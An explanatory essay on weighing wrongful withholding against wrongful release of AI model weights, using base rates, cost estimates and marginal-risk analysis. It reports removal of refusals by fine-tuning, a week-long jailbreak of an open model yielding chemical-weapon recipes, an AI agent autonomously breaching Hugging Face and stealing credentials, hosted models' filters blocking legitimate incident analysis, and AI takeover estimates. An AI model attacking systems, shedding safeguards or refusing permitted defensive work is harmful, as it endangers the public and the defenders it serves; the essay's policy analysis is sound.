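# Balancing False Positives and False Negatives in Decisions to Release AI Model Weights

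## The release decision and its two possible errors

A company that has trained an AI model can run it on its own computers and let people use it through a website or programming interface, or it can publish the model's weights, the file of numbers that defines the model, for anyone to download. This choice is hardest for the most capable models, because the skills in biology and programming that help a researcher can also help an attacker. The company has to choose before it knows how people will use the weights. It can err either by withholding a model whose release would have done more good than harm, or by publishing one whose release does more harm than good.

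### Weights, downloads and hosted access

A language model predicts the next piece of text by converting the text so far into numbers and combining them with billions of stored numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights step by step until the predictions are good. For leading models, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts. Anyone who has the finished weights can use the model without paying for training and needs only the hardware to run it.

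Open weights are parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. People often call models with open weights "open source", but strictly that term also covers the training code and data, which most developers keep private. Meta's Llama models, for example, come without training code and under a restrictive licence. A licence is also weak protection. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

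With hosted access, a user sends a request to the company's machines and gets back only the answer. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper that some companies let people take home, while others control every interaction with it. A developer that hosts its model can update the safety filters, watch for suspicious patterns, cut off a user or shut the whole system down. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. In 2026, for example, Anthropic banned accounts after it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Hosting doesn't give complete control, because some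 hosts let customers retrain a model through the interface, which can override its guardrails.

Such retraining is called fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to adapt a model to a minority language, legal drafting or medical notes, but it can also remove safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained to refuse harmful requests can stop refusing them after further training on a small number of harmful examples. Even harmless training data can accidentally weaken its refusals. Users don't all need the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and republish the altered model for everyone else. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the search term "abliterated",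 which means that someone has removed their refusals. This count of search results is little evidence of how dangerous any of those models are. A developer that publishes weights therefore also gives users access to whatever versions a capable stranger could make from them.

The developer also cannot take back weights it has released. Hosting sites can delete the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but it still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Flaws are also harder to fix after release. Whoever hosts a closed model can fix a flaw for all its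 users at once, whereas a patch for open weights reaches only the people who install it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) observes that malicious users have an incentive not to install it.

The choice is therefore lopsided, because a developer who withholds a model's weights can still release them later, while nobody can recall them after release. But if a developer delays release by a year, the research and defensive work that people would have done with the weights in that time is permanently lost.

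### Two decisions and two states of the world

The developer either publishes or withholds, and the release either would do more harm than good or would not. That gives four cases.

| | Release does more harm than good | Release does more good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer withholds** | Correct withholding (true positive) | Wrongful withholding (false positive) |
| **Developer publishes** | Wrongful release (false negative) | Correct release (true negative) |

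In the release decision, "positive" means "judged dangerous". A false positive is therefore a safe model judged dangerous, and a false negative is a dangerous model judged safe. MacEwan University's *Type I and Type II Errors* gives a medical example, in which a false positive is a healthy person whom the doctor declares diabetic and a false negative is a diabetic whom the doctor sends home.

Drug regulation often uses these terms the other way round. Chaudhuri and Lo, writing on the approval of medical products, call it a false positive to approve an ineffective therapy with dangerous side effects, and a false negative to refuse a safe and effective one. Arnold Kling explains in his *AP Statistics Lectures* that the regulator starts from the assumption that a new drug does not help and looks for evidence that it does, so a "positive" finding is a finding of benefit. Usage varies even in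 drug examples, since the teaching site JoVE uses "false positive" for a regulator that bans a safe medicine. "Wrongful withholding" and "wrongful release" are therefore safer terms wherever confusion could arise.

### What "dangerous" describes

The table's columns describe two kinds of release, not two kinds of model. A release is dangerous if it does more harm than good compared with the developer's best alternative, which might be hosting the model, waiting six months or giving copies to a few laboratories. A model with alarming capabilities can still be harmless to publish if equally capable weights are already on the internet. Publishing a model might also be better than locking it away but still be the wrong choice, if hosted access would deliver most of the benefit with much less of the harm. The *Open Model Weights Report* from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency,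 similarly counts only the risks that open weights add to those from closed models and other existing technology.

Which error is worse can change over time. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in widely used software and no one else has anything like it, publishing the weights gives attackers a tool before the software's maintainers can react. A year later, two rivals may have published comparable models and the maintainers may have repaired the worst flaws, so publishing the same weights would be fairly harmless. Seger and colleagues expected that some models would be too risky to open at first but perhaps safe later, once society has become more resilient and safety mechanisms have improved. In Tse and colleagues' framework, the same capability can fall on either side of the risk threshold depending on how well the receiving society can absorb the harm at the time. The answer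 may change within months, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lead of the best closed models over the best open ones at less than a year. The risk could also grow after release, because better fine-tuning methods or better tools around a model might make old weights more useful to an attacker, and by then the developer can do nothing about the copies.

### What a test result is worth

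The developer has to decide without knowing which column of the table applies. Its evidence comes mostly from tests, and three quantities determine how far a test result should change its opinion. The *prior probability* is the chance that the release is dangerous, as judged before the result is known. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless models that it clears.

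In a hypothetical set of 100 models, 10 would be dangerous to publish and 90 harmless, so the prior is 10%. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models and misses 2. It clears 81 of the 90 harmless models and wrongly flags 9. Of the 17 flagged models, 8 are dangerous, so a flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous. Because there are nine times as many harmless models as dangerous ones, even a 10% false positive rate produces more false flags than true ones, which makes the chance much lower than the figure near 80% that many people expect.

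Bayes' rule is the general form of this count:

probability of danger after a flag = (prior × sensitivity) ÷ [(prior × sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − specificity)]

With the numbers above, that is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If 30 of the 100 models had been dangerous, the same test would have flagged 24 of them along with 7 harmless ones, and a flagged model would have had a 77% chance of being dangerous. Two reviewers can therefore read the same test report, calculate correctly, and still disagree about the release because they started with different priors. A real developer has only one model to assess and no record of 100 similar models with known outcomes, so its prior is a judgement based on comparable models and is open to dispute.

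A clean result needs the same care. The test cleared 83 models, 2 of them dangerous, which leaves a risk of about 2.4%. That figure is right only if the test's sensitivity is 80%. If the testers are less skilled than the attackers and catch only 5 of the 10 dangerous models, the risk among cleared models rises to 5 in 86, or nearly 6%, and a clean result looks the same in either case. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that present tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang, who quotes him, also reports that in the same month Anthropic could not confidently rule out, after extensive evaluation, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

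### Why moving the cut-off does not help both ways

Most tests produce a score, for instance the share of steps in a difficult laboratory procedure that the model gets right, and somebody then chooses the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Suppose the developer withholds every model at or above the cut-off and publishes every model below it. For the 100 models, three cut-offs might give these results:

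| Cut-off | Dangerous models published (of 10) | Harmless models withheld (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 2 |
| Middle | 2 | 9 |
| Low | 1 | 27 |

Some harmless models score high on the test and some dangerous ones score low, so no cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Lowering the cut-off from middle to low withholds one more dangerous model and 18 more harmless ones. A developer that withholds every model makes 90 wrongful withholdings and no wrongful releases, while one that publishes every model makes 10 wrongful releases and no wrongful withholdings. If the evidence stays the same, a call for "more caution" or "more openness" is a call for a different cut-off in this table, which reduces one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

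*What are type I and type II errors?*, a page in the documentation for the statistics program Minitab, advises analysts to decide which error has more severe consequences before setting the risk of either. Counting errors doesn't show which kind is worse. The high cut-off produces the fewest errors, 7 compared with 11 and 28 for the other two, but 5 of those 7 are releases that no one can reverse.

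### Three ways to do better

Better evidence can reduce both errors at once. A more accurate test that flagged 9 of the 10 dangerous models and only 5 of the 90 harmless ones would make fewer errors of both kinds than the middle cut-off. In ordinary statistics, a larger sample often has this effect but takes more money or time, as StatsRef's *Types of error* points out. For AI models, adding more test questions helps less than one might hope. A thousand more questions make the score steadier, but testers who put them to a model that still refuses harmful requests learn little about what it can do once someone has removed the refusals.

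The developer can also consider options between releasing the weights and withholding them. *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) examined a similar choice in the use of AI predictions to screen materials by their band gap, a property that governs how a material conducts electricity. In one representative run, the model with the best benchmark score led to 613 false decisions, while a procedure that sent ambiguous candidates for further measurement led to none. Across runs, that procedure cost less as long as one measurement cost less than about a fifth of a false decision. The example overstates what a developer could gain, because an extra measurement can settle a material's band gap, but no available test can settle what a published model will do in the world. Still, a middle course is most valuable in uncertain cases. Tse and colleagues hold that the question is often which channel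 to use, and cite Z.AI's own model GLM-5.3, which went first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and the programming interface, and to public download only after further safety evaluation. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 also treats hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate approvals, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

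Finally, a developer that learns more can publish weights it first withheld, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already released. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a page critical of the US drug regulator, argues that approving a harmful drug is an error that corrects itself because the victims are identifiable, while a wrongful refusal stands because its victims go almost unnoticed. The first point does not apply to weights, because no regulator can recall them, even though the harm may be just as visible. The second probably does apply, since nobody meets the patients or security teams that an unpublished model would have helped. A developer that withholds a model provisionally therefore needs to set a date or condition for reconsidering, or the refusal will become permanent.

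## Estimating the cost of each error

In the example of 100 models, the middle cut-off led to 2 wrongful releases and 9 wrongful withholdings. Whether that is a good result depends on the cost of each error relative to the developer's best alternative. If publishing a model adds $500 million of harm and $100 million of benefit compared with hosting it, the wrongful release costs $400 million. If publishing would have added $100 million of benefit and $20 million of harm, withholding the weights costs $80 million.

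Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, writes the value of a release policy as a sum over all future time:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b(t) is the benefit per year at time t, H(t) is the harm per year, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later benefits and harms count for less. I is a one-time loss that arises because nobody can undo the policy. The cost of an error is the difference between W for the policy the developer chose and W for the best one it could have chosen. Commey doesn't estimate how bad a catastrophe would be, so the user has to supply that number. The formula is mainly useful for sorting benefits and harms into the right terms. For instance, ordinary misuse belongs in H, so anyone who also puts it in I counts it twice.

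### What a wrongful release can cost

In biology, people fear that a model will help someone with modest training make a weapon that now takes an expert. The expected number of deaths is the number of people who try, times the extra chance of success that the model gives them, times the deaths if they succeed. Nobody knows any of these numbers well, and demonstrations of dangerous output are weak evidence about them. Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week getting around the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CBS News reported that the model then produced recipes for chemical weapons such as the nerve agent sarin. This shows that the safeguards failed, but not that the recipes work or that a novice could follow them.

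Losses from hacking are more frequent and usually smaller. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented a ransomware attack in July 2026 that an AI agent carried out on its own. A later version targeted trained AI models on company networks. Such models are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Neither case shows how much of the damage depended on open weights, since the attackers might have succeeded with a hosted model or ordinary tools.

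Open weights also change an attacker's risk of exposure. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers held back from hosted models because using one could reveal their methods and targets to the provider. He thinks GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, removed this worry. If he is right, part of the harm from a release comes from skilled people who already had access to a capable model but were afraid to use it. Some attackers used hosted models anyway. In a threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described cases involving its hosted Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026.

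The harm also lasts as long as people keep using the copies. Suppose that misuse of a model does $10 million of damage a year. If the developer hosts the model and stops the misuse after six months, the damage is about $5 million. If the weights are in circulation and nothing else changes, the damage continues indefinitely, and its present value at a discount rate of 10% a year is $100 million. If improving defences shrink the yearly damage at a rate of 40% a year, the total falls to $10 million ÷ (0.10 + 0.40), or $20 million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how fast defences improve, which the developer can't control and can only guess at.

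### Rare losses and the average

Most wrongful releases would probably do limited damage, while a very few might do an enormous amount. A hypothetical set of 1,000 wrongful releases shows what this does to an average:

| Wrongful releases | Loss from each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | $50 million | $49.5 billion |
| 9 | $5 billion | $45 billion |
| 1 | $5 trillion | $5,000 billion |

The typical loss is $50 million, but the average is about $5.1 billion because the worst case accounts for 98% of the total. An analyst who leaves that case out as too speculative will greatly underestimate the average loss.

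Experience is a poor guide to a loss of this kind. Someone who looked back on 200 wrongful releases from this set would have an 80% chance of finding no catastrophe among them, and would then conclude that a wrongful release costs well under $1 billion. No one can observe the one-in-a-thousand figure either, so two careful people can differ by a factor of 100 in their estimates of it without either making a mistake. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the worst case adds $50 million to the average instead of $5 billion.

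### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried in 2025 to quantify both sides. He guessed that publishing models that could significantly help amateurs, such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if only well-guarded hosted models had this ability. This is an average over possible futures, so there might be few or no deaths from this cause in most years and millions in a rare year.

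He started from COVID-19, which he took to have killed around 30 million people, and thought open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires an increase nearer 0.3 points, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID. He called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many at least slightly competent bioterrorists there are, and heavily publicized early incidents could inspire more.

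If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, because they would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% above its level with hosted access to the same model. He would have judged the releases harmful on these figures alone.

He nevertheless slightly favored releasing weights because of a larger danger, that much more capable AI systems will escape human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected death toll from takeover and other AI causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the AI companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so lowering that number by one part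 in 16,000 would be enough to offset 100,000 deaths.

By the same arithmetic, if open weights raised the takeover risk by one part in 16,000, they would double the damage instead of cancelling it. Greenblatt himself counted one such effect, that open weights help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thought was probably bad on balance. Nobody can measure an effect this small in either direction, so his conclusion depends on a judgement about which effect is stronger. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could accept his method and still oppose the releases.

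Greenblatt also said that open release would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. He added that the benefits would shrink if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. He did not campaign for release, because the deaths were a large harm to accept for an uncertain gain.

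Greenblatt applied this reasoning to gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025. He estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism, but would prevent more deaths than it caused in the long run. The estimate of 2,000 takes into account that other developers also publish risky open models, and he thought it would be higher if OpenAI were the only one. He saw a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, meet OpenAI's own threshold for high biological and chemical risk, and was not satisfied that OpenAI's tests had ruled this out. He tentatively supported the release, and mentioned that Redwood would probably find the model useful for its own research. Another participant in the discussion thought the model posed next to no risk because it was much less capable than its benchmark scores suggested. All of Greenblatt's figures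 are his own judgement and are not based on a record of attacks.

### What a wrongful withholding can cost

The costs of withholding are more varied. On 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies described most of them in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI. He read the letter as an attempt to prevent US government limits on open models.

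Many supporters of open weights see research and independent audit as the main benefits. With the weights, outside researchers can retrain a model, run a version that does not refuse requests, and examine the numbers inside it as it runs. The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. A developer can invite auditors to examine a closed model, but the developer chooses the auditors and what they may try. One reader objected to Greenblatt that safety researchers had barely used the full-size weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and worked mostly with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. If that is typical, a developer could publish its small models and withhold its largest with little loss to safety research. However, participants in the same discussion expected researchers to use larger models more as the tools improve.

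Privacy matters most to users with material they can't send to another company, such as patient records or evidence from a break-in. With hosted access, the provider may see every request and answer, which Commey counts as a drawback of controlled access. Some customers can solve this with a contract. Others, including anyone who doubts the provider's security, would need the weights.

Open weights are also cheap to use. Any company with the hardware can offer an open model, and competition then pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing, as Nagle and Yue explain in an MIT Sloan article. The online bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. This self-reported figure doesn't show whether the engineers' work stayed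 as good. It also reflects the value of having any open models, rather than the value of releasing one more. If one of several similar models had been missing, Revolut could have used another and kept most of the saving.

Concentration of power is the hardest of these harms to estimate. If a few companies control the best models, they decide who may use them and for what, and a government can put pressure on all of them at once. In June 2026, after reports that someone had got around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, the US government invoked export controls to stop the company from distributing that model and Mythos 5, Forlini writes. A customer who had downloaded an open model would have kept it. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute warned in 2023 that some models might be too risky to open. She now regards preventing mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for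 open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. If she is right, an estimate that counts only lost research, privacy and savings leaves out the main harm.

However, that cost is difficult to assign to any single decision, because one developer withholding one model hardly changes who controls AI, while a rule followed by every developer could change it a great deal. Open weights are also only a partial remedy. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Scott Alexander, 2026) says they might make the difference between free yeomen and corporate serfs, but adds in a footnote that people who have the weights can use a frontier model without being able to improve on it.

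### The Hugging Face investigation

Withholding weights can also weaken defence, and the best-known example comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 the company found that an AI agent had broken into its internal systems. The agent had used a malicious dataset to exploit flaws in the company's data processing and run its own code on one of the machines. It had then stolen credentials and spread through several computer clusters over a weekend.

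Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team used language models to analyze the log of the attack, which held more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried leading models (Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News) through their commercial interfaces. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, identify the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days, and that no attack data or credentials left its systems.

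Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Forlini that open models had let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that the safeguards had impaired defence and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble.

The case shows that a hosted model's refusal can delay defenders during an emergency and that an open model can take over the work. To support his conclusion, Sacks would also need to know how often this happens and how many attacks the same filters prevented elsewhere, and one case can't show either. A provider could also fix this problem by giving verified investigators a version with looser filters, without publishing any weights. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it advised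 defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

GLM-5.2 was also not the most capable model available. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, and AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, put it 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The team needed a competent model for this job that it could run itself. The case is good evidence for having such a model available, though it does little to show that defenders would lose much if a developer withheld a stronger one.

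OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the attack came from its own models during an evaluation. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the testers had deliberately reduced the models' refusals and no outside adversary was involved. The article also warns that the early facts came from the companies themselves. Delangue, whose business is built around open models, had argued that attackers already use unrestricted agents and that defenders need the same. An accident in a closed developer's test is poor evidence for this, though it may well be true of criminals.

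### Three asymmetries

A developer can correct a wrongful withholding by publishing the weights later, so the cost depends on how long the error lasts, and any estimate needs to state that period. If users lose $20 million a month, withholding for six months costs $120 million and withholding for three years costs $720 million. A developer can't limit the cost of a wrongful release in this way, because the harm fades only when defences improve or newer models make the old one irrelevant to attackers. Withholding can also do permanent damage. Commey mentions a break-in at the provider, political capture, and the failure of a service on which many users depend. His main calculation sets these losses at zero for hosted access, which favours withholding, and he tests other values separately.

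The harm from wrongly releasing a model is also easier to see than the harm from wrongly withholding one. A company that loses its data to an attacker knows it and can say so. People who would have benefited from an unpublished model mostly don't know what they missed, and a researcher who can't get a suitable model usually works on something else. The Hugging Face case is a rare exception, because the team tried blocked models and an open one on the same log within days and then wrote about it. A developer that relies on complaints and news reports will therefore tend to underestimate the harm from withholding models.

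But we can see a victim without knowing which model the attacker used. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it could not tell whether a hosted model or an open one had driven the attack. A hosted provider can search its records for misuse, as Anthropic did for its threat report, but the developer of an open model has no records of what people do with downloaded copies. Public lists of incidents will therefore undercount cases involving open weights. This makes release look safer than it is. The harm from withholding is also underestimated, because its losses are invisible, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

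The developer bears only part of the cost of either error. Commey represents a private laboratory's interest as its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory bears. If a release earns $30 million and does $200 million of harm, a laboratory with a χ of 10% bears only $20 million of that harm and comes out $10 million ahead. Likewise, a developer that earns $30 million more from hosting a model has a reason to keep the weights private even if publishing them would be worth $300 million to everyone else.

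### What the letter and its critics dispute

The companies behind the July letter and Anthropic, their most prominent critic, agree on a good deal. The signatories accept that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied within days and denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition. He also called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many of the signatories sell products that run on open ones.

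The signatories and Amodei disagree mainly about defence. The signatories argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need comparable models, and that many independent teams will find and repair weaknesses as they do in open-source software. On this view, wrongly withholding a model is harmful because it deprives defenders of a tool they need. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that broad access helps attackers more. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for COVID-19 vaccines. He therefore expects a wrongful release to do more harm, and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle the question before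 release.

Each argument could be right in its own field. Shevlane and Dafoe, whom Commey cites, held that the balance depends partly on whether defenders can absorb the new knowledge and deploy a fix. Software companies can often fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines, but nobody can do that for people exposed to a new virus. A developer should therefore estimate the defensive benefit separately for each field, because a large benefit in cybersecurity is not evidence of one in biology.

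Alexander instead disputes the estimate of how much damage open weights would do before governments reacted. He is neutral on open weights and doubts they can last, but he would rather wait for visible harm than spend political effort on a ban now. He points out that Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks by non-state groups has a median death toll of zero, and that AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He expects that an AI-assisted anthrax mailing that killed two people would be enough for governments to ban everything. Hacking would provide an even earlier warning, since it is common and does not threaten civilisation. In the meantime, the public would keep the benefits of open weights, and supporters of open weights would have a chance to prove him wrong.

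A median of zero describes only the typical attack, though, and the average depends on the rare exceptions. Alexander answers that smaller attacks will come first, but he concedes that bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that there may be no attack between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. His argument also requires investigators to discover that AI helped, which is harder when the model ran on the attacker's own computer. And a ban would stop new releases without removing the weights already in circulation. Waiting for a warning is therefore safe only if no model published before the warning can cause the catastrophe.

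## Working out what a release adds to what is already available

The earlier example of a wrongful release involved $500 million of harm and $100 million of benefit. If attackers could have done 90% of that damage with a rival's model, the release added only $50 million of harm and was the right decision. If they could have done 60% of it, the release added $200 million of harm and was still a mistake, though a smaller one. To judge whether a release is dangerous, a developer therefore has to estimate what attackers could do without it.

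### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other models and tools. The term entered the debate on open weights mainly through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, a language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but much of that information is already on the public internet.

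Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The analyst first identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences against it. The analyst then sets out the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easy the added risk is to defend against, and the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published studies of misuse with these steps and found six of them incomplete. They wrote that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk, though being incomplete did not make them wrong.

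They also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find software flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Photo editors had existed for decades, but fine-tuned open models let people without skill produce such images, often on an ordinary laptop or phone. Models have become much better at hacking since the first judgment was made in February 2024, so a developer could not rely on it now.

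Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their method as a complete rule for release decisions. It has no step for weighing benefits against risks, and it can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, so it depends on which baseline is chosen. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines that developers could use, including unaided human performance, the models available in some past year, the developer's own previous model and a competitor's current one.

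OpenAI's open model gpt-oss shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Zhang reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger version scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model and about the same as open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. gpt-oss therefore added little to what those open models already offered. But the best models on this test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts, so all of them might add a great deal to what a novice could do with only a search engine, if test scores reflect how useful the models are in real laboratory work.

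A hosted model is a questionable baseline for an open one because its provider can withdraw it very quickly, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. If a developer releases a model's weights because attackers can already misuse a rival's hosted model, and the rival then fixes the problem, attackers will rely mainly on the released copy. The comparison is safer if the developer considers how long attackers will be able to misuse the hosted model, as well as whether they can today.

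### Actors and their substitutes

The estimate also needs to specify the attacker, since an expert may learn nothing from a model that teaches a novice a great deal. Zhang suggests describing each attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time available. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies' thresholds often leave unclear whether the person using the model is a novice or an expert. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

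Commey considers three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for another route if a developer withholds its model. Opportunists would misuse a model that was easy to get but would not go to much trouble to get one. Distributed defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own systems.

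The next step is to list the substitutes open to each group. A state agency might steal the weights, buy hosted access through an intermediary, or train its own model on the answers of a hosted one (distillation). A hospital's security team could do none of these legally and would have to wait for someone else to publish a comparable model. A substitute also has to be adequate for the task. A model that is good at finding software flaws may still be useless for breaking into a network without human help.

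A rival's model may be an imperfect substitute even when it is just as capable. Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that must hold before a company can claim that weakening its own safeguards adds no misuse risk, and the same conditions apply to publishing weights. Attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, switching to it must be easy, and having both models must be no more useful to an attacker than having one. They thought the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because models with different strengths can do more in combination. A famous company's release might therefore enable attacks that an equally capable but obscure model had not.

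### How much a release adds for each group

Commey turns these estimates into a calculation by assuming that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that a group still has none after t years is then e^(−λt), and its average wait is 1/λ years. When a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, if an adversary's yearly success rates are 0.25 for stealing the weights, 0.30 for distilling the model and 0.40 for finding a comparable open model, its total rate is 0.95.

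Publishing the weights gives every group the model immediately. This adds nothing at time t for a group that would have had a substitute by then, and adds the model's full usefulness q for a group that would not. The expected addition is therefore:

gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

For illustration, Commey sets the rates at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The model's usefulness, in arbitrary units, is 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. None of these values comes from data. They give the following results:

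| Time after the decision | Gain for sophisticated adversaries | Gain for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 1 year | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0.23 |

After one year, the adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and the defenders a 50% chance, so the release has given the defenders slightly more. Before about seven months, the adversaries gain more, because the model is more useful to them and few of them have found a substitute yet. Two reviewers who agree on every number can therefore disagree about who gains more if one looks six months ahead and the other two years.

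Opportunists hardly look for substitutes, so their rate is close to zero and they gain almost the full usefulness of the model at any horizon. If that usefulness were 1.0 on the same scale, an opportunist would gain more than twice as much after a year as either of the other groups. The common argument that "the bad actors will get it anyway" is about sophisticated adversaries and does not cover people who would never have tried to get it.

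The gains also need to be weighted before they can support a decision, because a unit of capability may do more damage when attackers have it than it prevents when defenders have it. Defenders are not always the slower group. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and equal usefulness, a release adds 0.82 for adversaries after a year and 0.22 for defenders. This could happen if the developer had already given most security teams hosted access and kept its model weights well protected.

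### When faster adversaries justify a release

The faster adversaries find substitutes, the less harm a developer prevents by withholding the weights. Commey derives the rate of substitution above which releasing the weights becomes better than withholding them, using a simplified version of the model where harm grows in proportion to capability.

Suppose that adversaries with the model would do $35 million of harm a year, and that the discount rate ρ is 35% a year, the value in Commey's illustration. If they had the model from the first day, the present value of the harm would be $35 million ÷ 0.35, or $100 million. Call this amount H. If the developer withholds the weights, the harm begins only when the adversaries find a substitute, and its expected present value is H × λ/(λ + ρ). Withholding therefore saves the difference:

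harm prevented by withholding = H × ρ/(λ + ρ)

The developer prevents all $100 million at a rate of zero and about $27 million at a rate of 0.95. The amount prevented approaches zero as the rate grows.

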